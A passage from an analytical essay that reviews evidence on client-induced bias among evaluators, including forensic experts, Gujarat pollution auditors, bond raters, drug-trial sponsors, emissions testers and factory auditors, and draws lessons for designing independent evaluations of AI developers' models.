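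These experts had professional standards to uphold and no job with either side, yet many still leaned towards the client. Independence from the client's organisation therefore does not guarantee that evaluators will be unbiased once they know whom they are working for. The prosecution and defence experts leaned in opposite directions, so a court that hears both may be able to discount some of the bias. But an outside evaluator hired by an AI developer usually has no counterpart working for the public.

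The design can't show how much of the difference came from each side, because no expert believed the court had appointed them. In principle, one side's experts could have scored the offenders as a neutral expert would, while the other side's experts produced the entire difference.

Outside the laboratory, experts' existing views can also affect which clients they accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. So experts with strong views sometimes choose their side, but most of the psychologists did not. An AI evaluator could be subject to both effects if she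 took the work because she already trusted the developer, then became more favourable to it once hired.

After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's. Pacific Standard reports that the experts still did not see the bias in themselves. Rules that ask evaluators to declare any bias they are aware of would presumably have revealed very little here.

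### How much fixed scoring helps

The two sides' scores differed less on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R. The Static-99R relies on facts in the file, such as prior convictions, while the PCL-R requires judgments on which clinicians can reasonably disagree, such as whether a man feels remorse. The finding fits Kunda's account, since looser criteria make a welcome score easier to justify. McAuliff and Arter found something similar in 2016 among experts on suspected child abuse, who favored their own side particularly when the evidence was ambiguous. The PCL-R and the Static-99R differ in other ways too, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that fixed scoring rules narrowed the gap.

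Fixed scoring also leaves room for bias in how experts use the score. A 2014 survey by Chevalier and colleagues, which Palo Alto University summarises in *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, found that experts reported and interpreted the same instrument differently depending on which side usually hired them. The survey did not randomly assign experts to sides, so they may have differed before anyone hired them. An AI evaluator has similar freedom. Even if a test has fixed questions and automatic grading, someone must decide which earlier model to compare the result with and whether to call the risk "low" or "moderate".

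### Colleagues, audiences and experience

In 2000, critics of the "impossibility" argument cited an experiment that suggests pressure from colleagues can counteract a client's influence. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) had 44 pairs of business students play a game in which a "manager" stole 48%, 70% or 88% of an investor's money and an "auditor" tried to predict how much. An auditor who trusted the manager and predicted the lowest amount did well if the manager stole the least and lost money if the manager stole the most.

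In half the sessions, managers could build a good reputation in five practice rounds that didn't affect anyone's pay. Before each real round, they could then make a nonbinding promise to steal the lowest amount. King also put some of the auditors into groups. Group members wore name tags, chose a team name and knew that he would write on a board the name of whoever had the highest damages.

| Setting | Auditor trusted the manager | Manager stole the lowest amount |
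|---|---|---|
| No promises, no group | 42% of choices | 24% of choices |
| Promises only | 68% | 24% |
| Group only | 31% | 41% |
| Promises and group | 48% | 25% |

Promises made the auditors much more trusting, although they did not make the managers more trustworthy. Group ties brought trust back down to 48%, not significantly different from the original 42%. King concludes that the group had neutralised the bias. But the auditors in these groups still trusted managers almost twice as often as managers stole the lowest amount, so group ties only returned trust to its original level, which was already too high.

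When managers couldn't make promises, group ties made the auditors too suspicious. They trusted managers in 31% of rounds, although managers stole the lowest amount in 41%. The group seems to have made auditors more cautious whether or not caution was right, perhaps because nobody wanted to see their name on the board. Such caution may be acceptable in safety testing even when it is mistaken, because missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

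The evidence is also more limited than the percentages suggest. King tested about 200 choices in each setting as though they were independent, but they came from only 11 auditors. Counting each person once gave the same pattern with weaker statistical significance. The bias in this game differs from the kind AI evaluators worry about, because the auditors had no ambiguous evidence to interpret and trusting a dishonest manager cost them money. In the abstract of the final article, King (2002) calls the problem "unwarranted trust", a more accurate term than the "self-serving bias" in the title.

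Evidence about the managers' past behaviour also helped. Near the end of the game, King showed the auditors how much their managers had been stealing. In the sessions with promises and no group, trust then fell from 68% to 47%. An AI evaluator could compare a developer's earlier assurances with what its models later did, if the developer let her see both.

Colleagues don't always have this effect. In *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, people reviewing work from their own group did not disagree with it significantly more or less than outsiders did, though their confidence differed. The group's goals, and whether it will learn who made mistakes, may matter more than a sense of belonging.

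An evaluator's judgment can also depend on whom she answers to. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, in which auditors were more likely to issue a favourable report when they felt accountable to the client than when they felt accountable to others in their own firm. An AI evaluator who answers to regulators and outside scientists as well as the developer can't guess as easily what her audience wants, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that she would therefore reason more carefully. Neither Moore's team nor Murrie's tested whether such a mixed audience can offset the influence of a client whose wishes are obvious, so its value as a remedy remains uncertain.

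The evidence that experience protects against this bias is weaker. In the auditors' experiment, age and years in the profession made no difference to the results, although most participants were fairly young. The practising forensic experts whom Murrie's team recruited still favoured their client's side. The client did shift the auditors' approvals by only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with more than 1 for the untrained agents' private valuations. But the auditors only read about a client, while most of the agents sat beside a real one, so the smaller effect may have little to do with training.

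### Evaluators appointed by a court

A German experiment included evaluators who worked for neither side. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same summary of a suspected case of child sexual abuse and asked how credible the allegation was. They randomly assigned participants to work for the defence, for lawyers representing the alleged victim, or for the court. All the participants knew how German experts assess such cases, but only some had done so themselves.

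Earlier attempts to produce this kind of bias in the laboratory had mixed results. According to Otzipka and Volbert, Sauerland and colleagues produced it in 2020 by giving participants letters that argued for the side they worked for, and telling participants to consider evidence on both sides did not remove it. In 2023, Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and failed to produce the bias. The effect is evidently less dependable than the results from Murrie's team alone would suggest, at least when people know they are only playing a part.

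The 2026 results were mixed too. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average credibility rating was about 20 for participants working for the defence, 27 for those on the alleged victim's side and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed significance (p = .060). Participants also listed the evidence that had influenced them most, which the researchers scored from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim). The average scores were −0.88 for the defence, −0.69 for the alleged victim's side and −0.75 for the court. The difference between the two opposing sides was just significant (p = .047), but the court's evaluators did not differ significantly from either side.

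Otzipka and Volbert also tested a method from intelligence analysis that is meant to reduce bias. Half the participants listed the relevant evidence in a grid and marked whether each item fitted each possible explanation. They removed items that fitted every explanation equally well, then favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Among participants working for the defence, those who used it favoured their client slightly more, though this could easily be chance. The Static-99R fixes in advance which facts count and for how much, whereas the grid leaves both decisions to the evaluator. If this is why only one of them seems to help, a detailed template for AI risk reports will do little to reduce bias unless it also specifies what would count as a failure.

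The court's evaluators come closest in these experiments to having no client, but they also received different information. Each side's letter stressed the evidence that suited it, while the court's letter presented evidence for and against the allegation. People working for the defence found the case significantly easier to judge than those working for the court, probably because they had read a simpler account. A fuller test would have included court-appointed evaluators with a one-sided briefing. An independent AI evaluator who depends on the developer for information is in roughly that position.

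## Field studies in which the rules for evaluators were changed

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat earn their living from the plants they examine, whereas participants in the laboratory experiments had little at stake. In 2009 four economists and the state's environmental regulator changed the auditing rules for about half the plants in two industrial regions and kept the existing rules for the rest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the two-year trial in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, and the trial is probably the best evidence on separation from outside the laboratory.

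### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections were not keeping pollution within legal limits. Every year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

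The audits were still unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

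### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then did back-checks, which are repeat measurements by a second body to test whether the first evaluator reported accurately. For a random 20% of the readings, they visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have had an 89% chance of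 at least one being back-checked.

In the first year, auditors knew about the back-checks but faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the control plants. Nobody had warned the auditors there, and the regulator never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with an independent measurement under both sets of rules.

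### Readings just under the limit

The pattern was clearest for fine particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and 73% of all their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

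The back-checks did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had saved money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which might explain lower readings but not why so many fell in one narrow band.

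The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who had measured one of these plants would have had good reason to report the result, since it would have pleased the client. Most likely, many auditors measured nothing and wrote down a number that would not attract attention.

The same comparison across eight air and water pollutants gives these approximate figures, which follow from the regressions that Duflo and colleagues report:

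| Share of readings | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

About 29% of readings were falsely reported as within the limit under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new rules, a fall of roughly 80%. These figures are net differences between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between the two doesn't prove that anyone lied.

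The treated auditors were still not fully honest. They placed 39% of fine-particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included some especially dirty control plants. When they reweighted the data to account for missing reports, they estimated that the new rules cut false compliance by 19 percentage points instead of 23.

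### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Treated plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and air pollution barely changed.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up had mostly been far above the limit, and often remained above it afterwards. The regulator's records show that it threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases where inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, which may explain these results. An AI developer is in a similar position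 if it narrowly misses its own safety threshold and faces no penalty.

The average also depends heavily on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated improvement roughly in half, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and other high readings, which suggests the measurements were real.

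In another arm of the trial, retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections. This doubled inspections from two to four a year, according to a longer report on the project, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The plants neither chose nor paid these inspectors, so adding independent inspections was evidently not enough to clearly reduce pollution. However, the estimated effect was about half that of the audit reform, and the data are consistent with the two working equally well.

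### Which part of the package worked

The new rules took effect together, and Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test each one separately. Their main comparison therefore can't show whether either separation or back-checks would have worked on its own.

The experiment can rule out some other explanations, such as the new rules attracting more honest audit firms. Some firms worked at treated and control plants at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the treated plants. The individual auditors may still have differed, because a firm may employ several teams. On a stricter measure, the gap between each audit reading and its back-check, the comparison within firms pointed the same way but was not significant (p = .12).

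The higher fee alone probably had little effect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no measurements would have to spend an extra 26,000 rupees to do the job properly, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without checks, such an auditor would still have made more money by inventing numbers.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. When it began, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants, after falling for most of the previous year. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and two other things changed at about the same time. Auditors learned how accurate they had been, because the researchers applied the bonus formula to the first year's readings to show how it worked. The mix of audit firms also changed. Some of the jump could be due to this feedback or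 to the different auditors. The researchers also had no back-checks from control plants for the first year, so they could not directly compare the accuracy of the reports.

Back-checks may also have worked without separation. In the final season, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at *control* plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues think these firms realised that their reports on control plants might be checked too. They call this evidence tentative, but it is what one would expect if auditors had been misreporting because it was profitable and unlikely to be exposed.

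The researchers argue for keeping the whole package because each part closes a loophole in the others. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with occasional back-checks. If a regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks them, a plant can secretly pay for a good report, or the auditor can keep the fee and skip the measurements. The reasoning is sound, but the trial didn't test it. Proposals to assign AI evaluators, or to pay them from a common fund, would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat unless they also included back-checks.

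### Lies or sincere mistakes

Most of the false readings in Gujarat look like strategic misreporting. Audit prices suggest that auditors often reported measurements nobody had taken, which can't be sincere misreadings. Audit firms also reported differently at treated and control plants during the same months, which would be odd if they believed all their numbers. Before the trial, the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

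Duflo and colleagues present the trial partly as a test of the psychologists' claim that auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved with a client. The results show that better incentives can overcome a client's influence. But the psychologists were writing about honest people who interpret ambiguous evidence, and a pollution reading needs little interpretation. The agents in Moore's experiments, who did have to interpret evidence, stayed biased despite a small bonus for accuracy. The success in Gujarat is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would remove sincere bias.

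Some parts of the package might still help. An evaluator who doesn't have to please a client has less reason to want a favourable answer. She could also learn from back-checks that her errors always lean the same way, although the forensic experts who saw their own scores did not learn this. Even if she doesn't, a regulator who knows that her figures run 20% too low can correct them without her agreement.

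Back-checks also require a measurement that a second team can repeat. A second team could re-grade the 1,000 safety trials in the earlier example, but it would have much more trouble checking a conclusion that the overall risk is "low", because no independent measurement would settle whether that conclusion is correct.

Back-checks might also stop working over time. The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that, for the period they studied, the cost was about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300.

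### When the rated company started paying

A change in the American bond market instead made evaluators more dependent on those they evaluated. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

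*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during and after the four-year gap. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Moody's payment system did not change that year, so the comparison rules out causes that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession.

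In a 2011 research summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in ratings at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer around $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that created a stronger conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

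The main rival explanation is that S&P had learned more about the companies, because issuers that paid for a rating may have shared more confidential information with it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. If so, the higher ratings were at least partly correct, and the agencies became less independent but more accurate. An AI evaluator might face the same trade-off if a developer shares more with an evaluator it has hired than with an outsider.

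Confidential information would probably matter most for riskier companies, so S&P's raising the ratings of lower-quality bonds fits either explanation. The link with expected fees is harder to explain by better information alone. It seems fairly clear that the change of payer affected the ratings, but less clear that it made them worse.

New regulations are another possible cause. In June 1975, eleven months after S&P's switch, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from a few approved agencies to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, argue that this guaranteed the agencies' business and gave them less reason to be careful. They found that companies with the same Moody's rating were more likely to default if Moody's had issued it after the change.

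This doesn't overturn the comparison between the agencies. Both S&P and Moody's gained approved status, so the new rules could explain the result only if they loosened S&P's standards more than Moody's. Behr and colleagues also report that the regulations mattered more than the change of payer, but they studied only Moody's ratings, and Moody's had already changed its payer in 1970. Their finding does mean that Moody's was not a fixed benchmark. If both agencies became more lenient after 1975, the lack of a difference between them is weak evidence about whether either was right.

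S&P's earlier ratings may not have been neutral either. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), people acting as raters gave higher ratings when an important client had bet that a company's securities would rise, and lower ratings when the client had bet on a fall. Changing who pays can replace one bias with another, though investors who bought a printed manual in the early 1970s probably had less influence than one important client would.

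### Naming the outcome in advance

Another way to reduce explaining away is to keep the same evaluator but limit what she can decide after seeing the results. Medical researchers do this by registering a trial. Before they publish the results, they publicly declare the trial's primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones were.

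Without registration, researchers can measure many things and call the one with the best result the primary outcome. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one of ten unrelated measures is 22%, and with twenty it is 40%. The same formula applies to a developer that publishes the most favourable of several honest evaluations. The researchers may be sincere, since it is easy to decide afterwards that the measure that improved was the one that mattered.

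The later trials give some idea of how much this freedom could matter. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to lead with those results, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence for the effect of registration, because it compares different ways of reporting the same trials.

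Selective reporting probably doesn't account for all the earlier successes. A trial of a useless drug would have to measure about 33 unrelated outcomes to have a 57% chance of one good result. Some of the drugs clearly worked, since five of the earlier trials also found a significant fall in deaths from any cause, an outcome that leaves little room for interpretation.

### Other reasons for the fall

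Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change, and they checked several other explanations. About 60% of trials used placebos in both periods, so the change doesn't seem to come from later trials comparing new drugs with effective treatments, which might have been a harder test. Industry influence doesn't seem to explain it either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which should have pushed results in a favourable direction.

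The type of outcome also changed, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Judging by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about half the earlier trials and only four of the later ones measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing illness. With all of these trials left out, successes still fell from 7 in 14 trials to 1 in 21.

Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to dismiss as an explanation. If patients in the comparison group do better every year, a new drug has less room to improve their outcomes. Researchers may also have found the most effective heart drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin note that nearly all the later trials tested treatments supported by some earlier evidence, but that doesn't mean the benefits were as large as those of earlier drugs.

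The evaluators also changed somewhat. Outside researchers proposed and ran most of the earlier trials, whereas the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. The agency had no drug to sell or theory to defend, so it may have made the trials stricter. If so, some of the apparent effect of registration came from the change in oversight.

Registration also came late for many of these trials. Twelve of the 25 received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so researchers may have declared their outcomes when the work was well under way. Declaring outcomes late can still prevent cherry-picking if nobody has seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than declaring them at the start.

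Studies in other fields disagree about how much registration achieves. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for trial size and industry funding. One possible reason is that companies registered their most promising trials early. Many researchers also skipped registration. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies, estimates that the share of published trials on a register rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

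Psychology and neuroscience have a stricter version, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings. In one comparison, 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports considerably more rigorous and no less creative. But researchers who choose to submit registered reports may have been more careful to begin with.

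## Comparisons of dependent and independent evaluators in other industries

Researchers can rarely assign evaluators at random, as they did in Gujarat. More often they compare existing evaluators, such as scientists who are paid by a drug company and scientists who aren't. These studies can cover far more cases than an experiment, but dependent and independent evaluators may examine different things. If a company pays only for trials of its most promising drugs, those trials will have better results even if everyone involved is impartial. The value of each study therefore depends on how well it distinguishes lenient evaluation from a better product.

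### Who pays for drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). The evidence on harms came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show a difference.

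These ratios don't show that the scientists were biased. The company decides which drug to test, at what dose and against what alternative. It may choose a drug it has good reason to think will work, or compare its drug with a weak competitor that almost any drug would beat. It may also leave disappointing trials unpublished. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

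Lundh and colleagues conclude that standard checklists do not detect industry bias. Their review found no difference in how company-sponsored and other studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The company-sponsored studies were 25% more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. An AI developer's test could likewise be technically sound and still favour the developer, because the developer chose what to test.

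Six of the papers compared each study's conclusions with its own results. The two agreed 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in others (0.70 to 0.98). The review's summary doesn't give the underlying percentages, but if results and conclusions agreed in, for example, 90% of the other studies, they would agree in about 75% of company-sponsored ones.

This is the closest measure of explaining away in any of these fields, because it takes the results as given. A company that picks a promising drug or a weak competitor will get better results, but the scientists can still describe those results accurately. The main objection to the other two ratios therefore applies much less here.

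The finding is still fairly fragile, because it rests on six papers and the data are consistent with a difference of only 2%. The ratio doesn't show the direction of the mismatches, so a study with good results and an overly cautious conclusion would also count as a mismatch. Company-sponsored studies had a slightly larger advantage in their conclusions than in their results (34% against 27%), which is weak evidence that the mismatches favoured the product. But those figures come from different sets of papers, and the gap between them is well within the margin of error. The ratio also can't distinguish scientists who believed their generous conclusions from scientists who wrote what the sponsor wanted.

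A trial with academic authors isn't necessarily independent. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without involvement from the sponsor or a contract research firm. An outside AI evaluator who analyses the developer's own test logs also depends on data from an interested party.

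The Cochrane review's searches ended in 2015. A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, includes 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They did so in 93% of trials where only industry analysts had handled the data and 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Favourable results were therefore more clearly associated with who funded the trial than with who analysed the data. However, companies may share the cost of their riskier projects, which could explain the lower figure for mixed funding, and heavily cited trials are probably more successful than most.

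*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, but it is weak evidence of an exception. Positive conclusions were reached in 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 trials (64%) that declared other funding. The ratio of 1.26 is not far from the Cochrane figure, and 11 trials are too few to show whether the difference is real.

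### Emissions tests and the threat of losing a customer

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emission controls work. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Nearly all of these stations served paying customers, so the study mainly compares stations that had competitors nearby with stations that did not.

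Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect.

The garages had much more at stake than the test fee. Owners were 11% less likely to return the following year if their car had failed, and servicing and repairing a single 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could cost over $2,200 a year. In the earlier inequality, *B* is mostly this repair work. The expected penalty was low by comparison. The state audited every station at least once in 2010 but revoked or suspended the licences of fewer than 2% of them.

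A difference between the test rules for older and newer cars helps to rule out the possibility that cars in busy areas are in better condition or that mechanics there are more skilled. A mechanic can make a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes from its computer. To prevent this, the test also checks several indicators that reset when someone erases the codes and stay unset until the car has covered some distance. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unset indicators, but newer cars could have only one, which made it harder to pass by erasing codes. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance or more skilled mechanics should have raised the pass rates of both.

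Competition also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New stations responded to competitors much more strongly than established ones, although new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than average. These patterns suggest deliberate misreporting to keep customers, since a mechanic who erases fault codes to get a car through a test knows he is falsifying the result.

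The most awkward result for advocates of separation concerns 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. The organisations included city governments, universities and electricity companies. These stations did not become more lenient when they had competitors nearby, and they were stricter than the outside testers. In Bennett and colleagues' regression, a station of this kind with no nearby competitors passed about 4 percentage points fewer vehicles than a comparable public garage.

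Part of the gap may reflect real differences in condition, because police cars and utility vans probably get harder use than private cars with the same mileage. But a fleet mechanic also has no customer to lose, and his employer may want to find a fault before it becomes expensive. An AI developer has a stronger reason to want a pass, since a bad result could delay a product. The comparison still suggests that how much the tester stands to lose from a failed test can matter more than whether the tester is an insider.

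Brundage and colleagues recommend rapidly increasing the number of AI audit providers without compromising quality. But if developers can choose among them, the New York results suggest that adding providers could make audits more lenient, particularly those by new firms that need clients. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding by Becker and Milbourn that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

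The parallel is limited because a driver only needs the certificate and doesn't care whether anyone believes it. A developer that wants to reassure governments or large customers may prefer an evaluator with a reputation for strictness. Competition would then reward strict evaluators too, if those audiences could tell them from lenient ones.

### Factory audits, repeat visits and experience

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, use the case to introduce a study of the private auditors who check suppliers for large international brands. They obtained records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from one of the world's largest supplier-auditing firms, and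 counted the violations, such as child labour, underpayment or blocked exits, that auditors recorded.

Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. The same auditing firm did the work in both cases, so suppliers could not have produced this result by choosing a more lenient firm. Short and colleagues also compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the result either.

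A factory might still have improved around the time it started paying. But the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and people in the business told the researchers that this decision didn't depend on a supplier's violations or rate of improvement. That makes it less likely that buyers shifted the cost to their best suppliers.

Auditors also recorded fewer violations when at least one of them had audited the factory before. Factories may fix problems between visits, so the researchers controlled for the number of previous audits and for follow-up visits with a narrower scope. In effect, they compared a factory's fourth audit, for example, with other fourth audits, where one team included a returning auditor and the other was entirely new to the factory.

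A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, as the theory of moral seduction predicts. Short and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation, that returning inspectors look again where they found problems last time and overlook new ones. An AI evaluator who tests successive models from the same developer could easily develop this habit even if she did not want to please anyone. A new evaluator would help with either problem, but blind grading or the threat of penalties would do little to change the habit.

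Unlike teams with more experience of the factory, teams with more years at the auditing firm recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. Among teams with nobody over 30, the published coefficients imply about 6% more violations for the first additional year and about 3% more for an additional year after five. Managers at the firm said that experienced auditors learn tricks such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. Teams with more training in auditing skills also recorded more violations.

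All-male audit teams recorded fewer violations than other teams, a difference unrelated to the client. One possible reason is that many factory workers are women, who may speak more openly to a female auditor.

The main weakness of the study by Short and colleagues is that, unlike in Gujarat, nobody re-inspected the factories to check the auditors' counts of violations, and a higher count is not necessarily more accurate. But auditors have little reason to invent a violation such as a locked exit, so the higher counts are probably closer to the truth.

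### Consulting fees and long relationships in company accounts

The same questions have divided accountants for decades. An audit firm that also sells consulting has more to lose if it upsets a client, and a firm that has kept a client for 20 years may have grown too comfortable with that client. Moore and colleagues want tighter rules, but even they concede that the research on consulting fees and compulsory rotation of auditors is inconsistent.

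Audit quality is hard to measure because researchers can't see what the correct accounts would have been. They usually have to judge an audit by what happens later, such as whether the company corrects its accounts or goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor. Many poor audits never lead to such visible events.

Auditors and clients also don't pair up at random. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so new auditors may inherit a disproportionate share of troubled clients. Auditors tend to keep clients longer when there is less to dispute. A simple comparison could therefore make long tenure look beneficial even if familiarity made auditors more lenient. It could also make consulting fees look harmful even if they didn't affect the audit, because large contracts tend to go to large, complicated companies, whose accounts might contain more errors whoever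 audited them.

Short and colleagues cite research by Pierce and Toffel, who found that private monitors in other kinds of inspection were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell additional services. The New York garages fit this pattern, since they earned far more from repairs than from tests.

But it's not clear how far the comparison extends to accountants. Fear for their reputations may explain why, in the study submitted to the SEC, auditors warned *more* readily about large clients in trouble. Garages have less reason for that fear, because nobody traces a city's pollution back to one garage. An AI evaluator might be closer to the accountant if a serious incident would lead people to ask who had approved the model, and closer to the garage if the harm would be gradual or hard to attribute.

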